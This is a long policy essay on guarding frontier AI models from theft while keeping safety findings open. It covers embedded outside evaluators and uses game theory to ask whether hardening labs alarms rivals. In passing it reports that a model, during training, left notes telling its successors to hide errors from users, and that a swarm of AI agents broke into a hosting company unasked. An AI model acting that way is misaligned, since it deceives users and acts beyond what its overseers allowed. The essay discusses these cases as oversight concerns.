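When someone steals a file, the original stays where it was, and the owner may never find out. Aschenbrenner says that intelligence agencies find dozens of software flaws a year that take defenders an average of seven years to detect. If the American government cannot tell whether China has copied the best American model, officials may decide it is safer to assume that it has, because wrongly assuming the model is safe could mean losing a race without knowing that one was under way. An apparent lead would then no longer give them a reason to slow down.

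Andreessen's remark and Gladstone's estimate show that well-informed people do make pessimistic assumptions when they lack evidence, and Arnold bases a programme of military-grade security partly on Gladstone's findings. But none of them makes government policy. For the mechanism to work, officials would also have to speed up or strike because of a theft they only suspected, and there is no known example of that in AI.

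Distillation adds to the uncertainty. The American agencies say copying is central to the accused firms' development strategy. China's commerce ministry, responding to the Ding sanctions, attributed the country's progress to years of basic research and investment. Without the training records, American officials cannot tell how much of China's progress would continue if the copying stopped, so they cannot judge how large the American lead is.

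If doubt is the problem, the most useful security measures are those that help a lab detect what has left its systems, such as detailed access logs and monitoring of outgoing data. These are also among the less intrusive measures. Sarah Kreps, who thinks ambiguity is the main danger, suggests that a fast and more transparent race might be safer. Her reasoning supports better detection of theft but not general secrecy.

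### Copies beyond any agreement

An agreement between Washington and Beijing to keep a dangerous model out of circulation would not bind a terrorist group or a smaller state that had already obtained a copy. Aschenbrenner says Russia, Iran and North Korea are capable of stealing models. He compares the danger to nuclear proliferation, which the United States works to prevent even though its own arsenal would still be far larger than a new nuclear state's.

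Hendrycks and colleagues think that a public leak of a model able to help build weapons of mass destruction could be far worse than its theft by a rival superpower, because nobody could recall the copies and terrorists are much more likely than a government to make biological weapons. They point to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 despite the group's limited expertise. A third party's attack could also start a conflict between major powers. If someone used AI to bring down a power grid and concealed their identity, the country attacked might blame a rival state.

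This mechanism requires a model that gives attackers substantial help, and attackers who can obtain and run it. Fearon notes that producing a biological or chemical agent in quantity and delivering it are also difficult, and easier for the authorities to detect. A state that stole a model would have good reason to guard its copy, but an employee who believed that AI should be free to all would not, and Hendrycks and colleagues consider such insiders a serious threat. Distillation could also spread dangerous abilities without theft of weights, since DeepSeek and Moonshot have published the weights of many of their models.

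People who disagree about much else accept this part of the argument. Fearon doubts that AI will upset the nuclear balance and worries more about individuals and small groups. He observes that among eight billion people, more than one would release a deadly pathogen if AI made it possible. The security needed against such people is also relatively modest. Hendrycks and colleagues want labs to withstand well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, which is close to the third of RAND's five security levels and far short of a sealed facility that could hold off China.

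### Early protection or a late crackdown

Aschenbrenner expects the American government to demand a security crackdown eventually, perhaps just before superintelligence. Labs that had to make every change at once would lose far more time than labs that had improved gradually. Competition discourages each lab from tightening security alone, but he thinks the country would gain if they all accepted a 10 percent slowdown, because keeping 90 percent of a lead is better than having all of it stolen. The first steps could be ordinary ones, like those trading firms already use to protect secrets that an employee could pass on in an hour's conversation.

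The American response to much smaller incidents suggests that the theft of a flagship model would cause a confrontation. In October 2026, two months after the judge dismissed Ding's espionage convictions, the State Department sanctioned his company, as well as the start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three affiliates. The department says that MiraclePlus gave Ding's company seed money. MiraclePlus denies the investment and says that nobody contacted it before the sanctions, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). The Associated Press reported that China expressed "firm opposition" and promised unspecified "necessary measures". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also threatened sanctions over distillation.

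These penalties fell on foreign companies, so they are good evidence that a theft worsens relations between the two countries but weak evidence about whether Washington would also clamp down on its own labs. Early protection can also be harsh. Aschenbrenner's list of measures for state-proof security includes constant monitoring of researchers and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave", and one reason he wants the government involved is that it can threaten leakers with prison. Arnold would treat the most dangerous models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. A panicked government might impose the same measures faster and more clumsily, but much harsher ones are hard to imagine.

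### Where the controls would stop

An argument based on thefts that nobody can detect can be used to support ever tighter controls. If a lab finds no sign of a spy, its defences may be working or the spy may be very good, and an official who wants more control can always cite the second possibility. The same reasoning could justify restrictions on what researchers publish, whom they meet and where they work next.

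Arnold, who has written a good deal about the harms of excessive government secrecy, is aware of this. He proposes a tiered system in which low-risk models would stay unregulated and military-grade measures would apply only to models that crossed thresholds for abilities such as autonomous decision-making, strategic planning and preserving their goals under attack. A task force of lab executives, independent computer scientists and national security officials would set the thresholds. But he does not say who could challenge the task force's decisions, or how a model would move down a tier once its abilities became common.

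Aschenbrenner suggests a different limit, which is that American security only has to stay ahead of the effort China is actually making. In 2024 he thought that effort was not yet extreme. This standard is sensible, but only intelligence agencies can apply it, and the public would have to trust their estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues set the clearest limit by naming the attackers they want to stop and accepting that a superpower might still get in. In Aschenbrenner's view, that limit would not address the main danger.

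If officials tied each measure to a particular attacker and asset, as RAND's security levels do, they would at least have to explain what each new restriction was for. They could justify sealing off a dangerous model's weights fairly easily, but would have more trouble justifying a decision to stop a researcher from publishing a way to test whether the model is safe.

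## The case for guarding models while keeping safety knowledge open

The third group thinks the other two are wrong to treat guarding models and restricting safety research as one policy. Its members would protect the model itself from theft but tell outsiders what it can do, how it has misbehaved and why the company thinks it is safe.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, made this case in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He expects the first company to build AGI to hide it for some months while using it to develop stronger systems, because its leaders will fear a backlash, a shutdown and competitors speeding up. A few dozen people would have to work out whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their warnings to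 take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a superhuman system with goals its makers didn't intend, run by people who mistakenly believe it has the right ones. If they did get the goals right, the same few people would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

Government help with security could make this worse. A company that asks the president to help keep AGI out of Chinese hands gets better protection, but it also gains an ally against whistleblowers, because the president will regard anyone who talks as a traitor. The White House would also hesitate to consult outside experts, because they might leak.

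Kokotajlo used to think that openness would intensify the race. He changed his mind because he now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can anyway, and expects Beijing to find out what is happening even if the American public does not. He points out that the Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress. He wants companies whose models reach certain benchmark scores to post their best internal results publicly. They would also publish a safety case (a written argument that they are not endangering the public) and let employees criticise it online without approval. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to the models the company uses internally, but nobody outside would get the weights. He says he is not confident in the argument, and is even less confident in the specific proposals.

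If Chinese spies are good enough to make secrecy pointless, they might also be good enough to steal a model's weights, which Kokotajlo called "quite plausible" in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. But weights are easier to guard than news of the model, since one talkative employee can reveal that it exists and what it can do.

### Safety without a decisive lead

One can believe that AI needs strong safety governance without believing that America must keep a decisive lead over China. An essay in the Cairo Review accuses Anthropic of merging the two claims and argues that the combination is unstable, because the more convincingly a lab argues that AI could enable catastrophic attacks, the stronger the case for denying it to China. The essay welcomes a suggestion by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, that the United States use its lead to build an international safety body modeled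 on the International Atomic Energy Agency, potentially including China. The United States set a precedent for separating protection from rivalry in the 1990s, when it paid to help Russia guard its nuclear material.

Many people sincerely support both guarding models and keeping safety knowledge open. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development and for outsiders to check the labs' safety work. He also backed limits on chip sales to China, stronger protection against model theft and measures against distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Protecting a model that can design pathogens from theft makes people safer whichever country is ahead, while limits on chip sales mainly serve to preserve the lead over China.

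### Six kinds of information

How much a lab should disclose depends on the kind of information.

| Information | What a thief gains from disclosure | What the public loses from secrecy | Who could see it in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A working model whose safeguards he can remove | Little, if outsiders can test the model | Nobody outside needs a copy; evaluators can query the model on the lab's machines |
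| Training methods | A cheaper, faster way to build a similar model | Evidence of whether training rewards deception and how fast AI is advancing | Evaluators working inside the lab |
| Capability levels | A target to aim for, and a sense of which model to steal | Warning of what is coming | Regulators, before a model's release |
| Safety findings | Usually little, sometimes a way round a safeguard | Independent checks, and fixes that other labs could copy | Other labs' safety teams, until someone fixes the flaw |
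| Incident reports | Details of flaws that are still open | A true picture of how often things go wrong | Regulators and victims at once, with publication after repairs |
| Government test criteria | Tasks to train for, and hints about weapons | A means of judging whether the tests are sound and fair | Labs under test, cleared outside experts and legislators |

Weights are the easiest thing to restrict without hindering safety research, because a researcher can test a model without having a copy. But ten thousand research accounts with access to unreleased models would tempt people who want to train their own models on the outputs. Kokotajlo's proposed monitoring would have to detect this distillation, which labs have struggled to do among their own customers.

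The case for publishing capability levels is stronger than companies' behaviour suggests. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with a private version of the same report. There, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but thought a figure above two was plausible. It is hard to see how publishing that extra detail would have helped a thief, and it would have shown the public how close the company was to a threshold it had set for itself.

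Safety findings can often help other labs without revealing how to build a model. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* recounts OpenAI's published finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving notes advising its successors to hide errors from users. Any lab can check its own models for this behaviour, and the finding does little to help anyone copy OpenAI's.

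Incident reports are most useful when collected together, because a single event might be a fluke. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on that claim, but if it is true, the number of incidents matters more to the public than the technical details of any one case.

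Governments could publish which dangers they test for and what result would make them object to a release, but keep the test tasks secret, much as exam boards publish the syllabus and the pass mark but not the questions. Without a published standard, a company has little basis for contesting a decision. When the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5, reportedly after a warning from Amazon's cloud business, it was unclear who had the authority to decide. The Cairo Review concludes that agencies, cloud providers and labs seem to have improvised the process.

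### Evaluators inside the labs

Some information is too sensitive to publish but too important to leave to the company alone. Amodei proposes that every frontier lab give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic already publishes risk reports hundreds of pages long, but Amodei wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line highlighted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026).

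Anthropic committed to the plan without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Their access excludes customer data, legally privileged documents and the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks and incidents. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may challenge these publicly without revealing the redacted content.

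Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A partnership with the consultancy Accenture is at an early stage, although each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

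According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company followed in November with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR can set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises Apollo's right to explain publicly the limits on its work.

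Those limits are considerable. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. OpenAI may also ask for confidential evidence to be redacted, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

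NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI's announcement omitted the pledge and instead cited the White House Accord, a voluntary September agreement in which AI companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

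### When the evidence is also the recipe

Safety work can give away training methods, because explaining why a model is dangerous may require explaining how the lab built it. A METR project at Anthropic, separate from the work of METR's embedded team, illustrates the difficulty. METR used staff interviews and benchmark scores for unreleased models to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

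METR could publish that conclusion, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had difficulty even describing some of the redactions without revealing what they covered. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

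Kokotajlo's point that Chinese spies will find out anyway does not fully answer McCandlish, who was worried about other developers in general. A smaller American company or an open-source project cannot spy on Anthropic as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so it would learn something new from disclosure. A better reply is that labs can publish most safety findings, such as OpenAI's discovery about GPT-5.6 Sol, without revealing their training recipes. But most of the evidence about how quickly AI is improving itself is also part of the recipe. That pace is among the things the public most needs to know, and confidential review may be the only available check on it.

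Evaluators give spies another target. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key to publicly available models. Having evaluators work on company hardware and premises reduces this risk, but they still remember what they learn.

### Who decides what stays secret

Another objection is that officials will ignore these distinctions. The Moynihan Commission on government secrecy found in the 1990s that agencies with the power to classify information tend to use that power widely. An official worried about training methods could easily extend the restrictions to safety findings and incidents.

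Supporters of the third position can answer that confidential review does not require classification. When METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted version and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. METR is allowed to disclose that Anthropic has redacted material and whether its findings depend on that material. Someone who reads a classified file usually has no comparable right to publicly dispute what the government withholds. This is a good reason to handle most safety reviews under contracts or ordinary law and reserve classification for material such as weapons-related test questions. But the more defence work the labs do, the more of their information the government will be able to classify.

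### What confidential reviewers cannot settle

Critics also doubt that a few people sworn to confidentiality can stand in for the public. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and nobody has settled how to fund them independently. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Kokotajlo hoped that openness would bring ten to a thousand times more brainpower to the safety case, which no embedded team can supply.

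METR's record is the best reply to the worry about independence. METR (2026) wrote in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published both criticisms while depending on the company for access.

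A lab that dislikes such criticism could still choose a gentler evaluator next time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed requiring embedded evaluators by law, and in June he had called for a government agency that could block dangerous models, as The Decoder reported. A law would better protect evaluators' independence if it also stopped companies from choosing them.

Even a fully independent evaluator can only estimate how likely a model is to cause a disaster. How much of that risk other people should bear is a political question, as Starr argued about nuclear power. To decide it sensibly, voters and legislators need to know what the models can do and how often they have gone wrong, but they rarely need to know how to train one.

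## Does hardening a lab look threatening to a rival?

Even a lab that publishes its safety findings can alarm a foreign government, which sees heavy guards and has to guess why they are there. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) contrasted bars on a home's windows, which protect a family without threatening its neighbours, with the British navy. Britain needed a strong fleet to keep its sea lanes open, but any fleet strong enough for that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. An AI lab's defences could resemble either the bars or the fleet, depending on what the lab is building and how much of it a rival can see.

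### How fear feeds on itself

John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Where no authority stands above rival groups, each must fear attack and so seeks more power to protect itself. The others then feel less safe and prepare for the worst. Because no group can ever be completely secure, the competition continues even if none wants to conquer the others.

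The historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same predicament in *History and Human Relations* (1951) and called it "Hobbesian fear". A leader who knows he means no harm finds it hard to believe that anyone could sincerely fear him. According to *To put oneself into the other fellow's place*, Butterfield saw no prospect of statesmen overcoming this mutual suspicion, but Herz disagreed.

Jervis found a good example in the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Senator Tom Connally agreed that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear the alliance, just as only burglars fear a law against burglary. By that reasoning, any Soviet objection proved that the Soviets were planning aggression. An American official who said that only a thief would object to a lock on an AI lab would make the same mistake, because a rival might worry about what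 the lab will do with the model.

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis set out two models of how states blunder into war. In the spiral model, leaders arm or make threats because they expect the other side to back down, but it becomes afraid and arms as well. In the deterrence model, leaders make concessions because they expect the other side to be satisfied, but it sees weakness and demands more. Firmness is therefore the wrong policy towards a frightened state and the right one towards an aggressor.

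A spiral can occur even when every state acts rationally. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Stephen Van Evera traces spirals to three sources, one of which is the security dilemma. In that type, a state knows its precautions will threaten its neighbour and takes them anyway. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Charles Glaser likewise calls the security dilemma the rational foundation of the spiral model.

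### Vaults, nationality bans and military contracts

In his 1978 article Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on two things. One is whether attacking is easier than defending. The other is whether a state can tell its neighbour's defensive preparations from offensive ones. Together they produce four cases:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
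| Defensive steps look like offensive ones | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors, and striking first pays | A dilemma remains, but states can be secure together if they don't ask for too much |
| Defensive steps look different | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states can recognise each other and get some warning | Doubly stable |

A vault for model weights belongs in the bottom row. It resembles a fort, which can't be used to invade, or a hardened missile silo, which Jervis called purely defensive because it doesn't make a first strike easier. RAND's estimates suggest that thieves still have the advantage over most labs, so for now the vault belongs on the left. If the isolation that the SL5 Task Force wants proved able to stop a leading state, the vault would move to the right. A company's own checks for spies and bribed employees are almost as clearly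 defensive as a vault.

A ban on foreign nationals is harder to place, because a government might impose one only to prevent spying, or it might want to monopolise the technology or hold back a rival's scientists. Classified testing is also ambiguous, because outsiders can't tell whether the examiners are looking for dangers or choosing weapons. So are security clearances, which are a normal part of both weapons work and protecting secrets. All three belong in the top row unless the government explains them in a way that a rival can check.

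Military contracts are the most ambiguous. A model that finds flaws in software can help repair its owner's networks or break into someone else's, and the same contract could cover both. If breaking in is easier than repairing, the contract falls in the doubly dangerous case. Jervis noted that states pay special attention to steps a peaceful country would have no reason to take. In 1939, when Mussolini said that Hitler was arming for defence, Neville Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked what the extra weapons were for. A rival could ask the same about a lab's security measures, since fear of theft fully explains a vault but doesn't explain a contract to help plan military operations.

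Hardening a lab doesn't always reassure a rival, though, because a state that meant to use AI for conquest would also begin by securing its labs. Hitler built forts too, and in 1936 his foreign minister predicted that Central European countries would change their policies once they realised that France could no longer enter Germany. Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles looked defensive until 1973, when they covered its attack on Israel.

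In Jervis's account of nuclear deterrence, two countries keep the peace because each can destroy the other's cities. If one shields its cities, it threatens the other, because it could then attack without fear of retaliation. Protecting the missiles it would use to retaliate is stabilising. An AI lab could be like the cities or like the missiles, depending on what China relies on for its safety. If China relies on nuclear weapons that AI can't defeat, a guarded American lab is no more alarming than a guarded missile silo. If it relies on being able to sabotage a dangerous American project, as in the scheme of mutual sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, hardening the lab removes China's protection.

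### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. States A and B each choose between restraint, which means holding back from building the most dangerous AI, and racing to build it. A's payoffs are as follows, and B's are the mirror image:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3 | 0 |
| A races | 2 | 1 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if they wait for the stag, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the rest go hungry. Both states like mutual restraint best, but a state that holds back alone does worst. Officials sometimes overlook the best outcome. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did and if both did, but left out the case where neither did.

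Let p be a state's estimate of the chance that the other will restrain. Its expected payoffs are:

- Restraint: 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p
- Racing: 2p + 1(1 − p) = p + 1

Restraint is better when 3p > p + 1, which means p > 1/2. Suppose both states start at p = 0.6. Restraint is then worth 1.8 and racing 1.6, so both restrain.

Suppose State A now hardens its labs. If A restrains and B races, B can no longer speed up by stealing A's work, so A's payoff for restraining alone rises from 0 to 0.5. A's expected payoff from restraint becomes 3p + 0.5(1 − p), or 2.5p + 0.5. That exceeds the payoff from racing, p + 1, when 1.5p > 0.5, so A's threshold falls to 1/3. A can now do better by restraining even if it thinks B will probably race.

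This part of the example supports the defenders of strong security. Jervis thought that fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else, and that a state able to survive being cheated can wait for clear evidence before it reacts. Americans who opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb similarly argued that the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a while.

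But B might read A's new guards as preparation for a race, and its p might fall to 0.45. B would then expect 1.35 from restraint and 1.45 from racing, so it races. Once A sees this, it races too, because racing now gives it 1 and restraint only 0.5. Each gets 1 instead of 3, although both wanted mutual restraint and A only locked its labs. If A's restraint stays visible and B's p stays at 0.6, both keep restraining and each gets 3.

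Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how much suspicion this takes. Suppose B thinks that a state planning to race would harden its labs 90 percent of the time, and a state planning restraint 49 percent of the time. Seeing A harden would then lower B's estimate that A plans restraint from 0.6 to (0.6 × 0.49) ÷ (0.6 × 0.49 + 0.4 × 0.9), or about 0.45. If B thinks that both kinds of state would harden equally often, its estimate doesn't change. Hardening that every lab adopts early as standard practice should therefore alarm a rival less than a sudden lockdown at the one lab that seems close to a breakthrough.

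The example also assumes that hardening helps A only when A restrains and its rival races, but good security is useful when both race too. If hardening also raised A's payoff from 1 to 1.5 when both race, A's threshold would go back up to 1/2, and hardening would no longer encourage A to restrain. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports a related result from a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues, which combines the security dilemma with the economics of patent races. In that model, spending on safety can increase overall danger by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

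One counterintuitive remedy is to let B harden too. B's threshold would also fall to 1/3, so it would show restraint even at p = 0.45. Jervis records that in the late 1950s and early 1960s some American analysts hoped the Soviet Union would build hardened missiles, because a less vulnerable rival would be less nervous. But he warns that a rival might use its new protection as a shield for hostile acts.

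### *The Manhattan Trap*

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply this reasoning to superintelligence. Those who want the United States to race to build it believe that the first state to succeed will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept these beliefs for the sake of argument, but contend that they make racing self-defeating.

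If one country's superintelligence could neutralize a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat every army would also destroy its makers if they lost control of it, and the very rapid progress needed for a decisive lead would leave them little time to learn how to control it. If they did keep control, their country would face the concentration of power that Kokotajlo fears, and could lose the democracy it had raced to protect from China.

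Katzke and Futerman's most relevant argument for AI labs concerns espionage. If foreign spies can get into the project, the rival keeps pace and the lead is worth little. If they can't, a rival that expects to lose may turn to force. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons the rival might not attack, and see a problem with each. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no need to race. The leader might hide its progress, but they doubt anyone could conceal such huge data centres and so much electricity use. The rival might expect to win, but that implies a race so close that nobody has time for caution. Extreme security could also force the work into a few sites, where a single attack could do more damage.

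The dilemma means that a government closing off espionage should give its rival some other way to find out what is happening. A lab still has reason to keep spies out, because others could also steal the model and misuse it. The dilemma applies mainly to a project that looks close to military dominance, which James Fearon doubts any AI could achieve against a nuclear power.

Part of the evidence that a state falling behind would attack comes from Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. Katzke and Futerman cite a 2024 paper by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who drew on facilitators' observations of 43 sessions over four years and reported that the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This suggests that people find an attack a natural move when they are losing. But the players risked nothing, and the facilitators didn't run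 a controlled comparison of guarded and unguarded labs, so their observations can't show whether hardening makes an attack more likely. Apparently no one has published a survey of officials on how they would interpret a rival's lab security.

### How much trust restraint requires

Katzke and Futerman say that advocates of racing often assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They think the dangers of a race make the situation a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which states would race only because they expected others to.

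Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 when both race and 0 for restraining alone (the only reading of their table that fits their text). If p is the chance that the rival restrains, restraint is worth 10p and racing p + 1, so restraint is better when p is above 1/9. A state would restrain even if it saw only a 12 percent chance of its rival doing the same. They conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement. With these payoffs, the state in the worked example would still have restrained after the fall from 0.6 to 0.45.

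But the result depends heavily on the payoff of 0 for restraining alone. Katzke and Futerman's own assumptions imply that a state that did so would be at its rival's mercy, which they describe as a worst case for any government. The payoff should therefore be much worse than that of racing, not slightly worse. If it were −20, with everything else unchanged, the threshold would rise from 1/9 to 21/29, or about 72 percent. Good inspections would then matter a great deal, and so would anything that made restraining alone less disastrous. Katzke and Futerman are right that fear of a catastrophic race favours restraint, but governments also fear losing a race, which pushes them to take part in it.

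In another of their examples, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20 percent risk that China will build it, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about national survival will build it, even though this endangers all of humanity. An agreement that lowered the risk of China building it to below 10 percent would reverse the decision.

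Such an agreement needs inspections, and inspections conflict with secrecy. Katzke and Futerman cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because monitoring that reveals enough to prove compliance often reveals enough to endanger the country under inspection. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic that superintelligence projects can avoid this problem, because such projects would need the largest data centres, which other countries can observe from outside. Those countries would still struggle to tell what a data centre was training. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that checking would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power.

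They also expect a superintelligence project to look different from civilian AI. The leading labs currently sell the same families of models to businesses and to the Pentagon, so a rival has good reason to doubt the distinction. Their suggestion to keep the computers that train the most advanced systems away from those that run military AI would help, because an inspector could then visit the first without seeing the second. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggest a broader measure, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable through watermarks, separate hardware or special safety rules. In Jervis's terms, Vaynman and Volpe are trying to move AI from the top row of his table to the bottom.

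### Signals that an aggressor would not send

Promises don't help much, because an aggressor would make the same ones. Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) argues that a state can build trust with costly signals, which are actions that a state seeking only security would be willing to take but an aggressor would not. Mikhail Gorbachev's 1988 announcement that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million troops was convincing because a country planning to invade Western Europe would have wanted to keep those troops. Glaser had argued in the 1990s that states can also show peaceful motives by signing arms control agreements, choosing defensive forces or limiting their own weapons without waiting for others.

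Hardening a lab is a poor signal by this standard, since peaceful and aggressive states both want to keep their secrets. Opening the largest data centres to inspectors or accepting a limit on the size of training runs would be a better signal, because a state that meant to race would be giving up its best chance of winning. A state could do both and still keep its model weights secure. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller also lists transparency and technology-sharing deals among the ways to avert attacks on AI projects.

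A state that gives something up to send such a signal also takes a risk. If the rival concludes that the state badly needs an agreement, it can threaten to walk out unless it gets more. Jervis suggested breaking a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has kept its word and loses little if it hasn't. For AI, each government might let the other visit one of its data centres before they discuss limits on training.

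### When the rival really is an aggressor

All of this assumes that the rival would be content with mutual restraint. Jervis warned that people who are too alert to the security dilemma may mistake an aggressor for a state that is only afraid. Partly because of how they explained the First World War, British leaders thought Hitler had limited grievances and would settle down once they had met them. Their policy was disastrous against Hitler, though it would have suited a Germany that wanted only security.

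In the worked example, reassurance can't solve the problem if B wants dominance, so that racing alone is worth 4 to it instead of 2. Restraint is still worth 3p, but racing is now worth 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1. Racing is better by 1 whatever B believes about A, so an honest promise, a costly signal or a perfect inspection of A's labs wouldn't change B's choice. Reassurance could even do harm if A slowed down while it waited for B to respond.

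A government usually doesn't know whether its rival is expansionist or only frightened. Strong security against theft is useful in both cases, because it hinders an expansionist rival and need not frighten a cautious one that can see what is happening by other means. Nationality bans and military contracts are riskier, because they do the most damage if the rival was only frightened. The argument about expansionist rivals therefore justifies strong security against theft more easily than the full range of national security measures.

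### Telling a spiral from successful deterrence

Suppose a government hardens its labs and then detects fewer attempts to steal from them. The hardening may have deterred thieves, or the thieves may have become harder to detect or moved on to a less secure company. Deterrence is the better explanation if the government is good at detecting attempts, if attempts also decline at other labs, and if known spies give up or report that the work has become too difficult.

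If hardening a lab set off a spiral, the rival would speed up its programme after the new measures rather than before them. It would also respond in ways that matched its fear, such as moving its researchers behind fences or giving its army a larger role. If its plans were already under way and didn't change, the hardening probably didn't cause them. Private discussions are better evidence than public complaints, since a state that felt threatened and a state that could no longer steal from the lab would both complain. Historians usually have to wait decades to read records of those discussions, although an intelligence agency may learn something sooner.

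A government can best test whether a rival is insecure or aggressive by easing one of its own security measures. Jervis observed that a heavily armed state may be insecure rather than aggressive, and that an insecure state will reduce its arms if others conciliate it and match theirs if they confront it. An aggressor would accept the concession and ask for another. A government could try this while still protecting its most sensitive work, perhaps by dropping a nationality rule for researchers who work only on published safety methods and seeing whether its rival did anything similar. One refusal would prove little, because a frightened government might suspect a trick.

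Better security might both stop a rival from stealing models and convince it that it must build its own faster. A government that counted only thefts would think its policy had succeeded.

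## How Beijing reads American measures, and whether talks survive them

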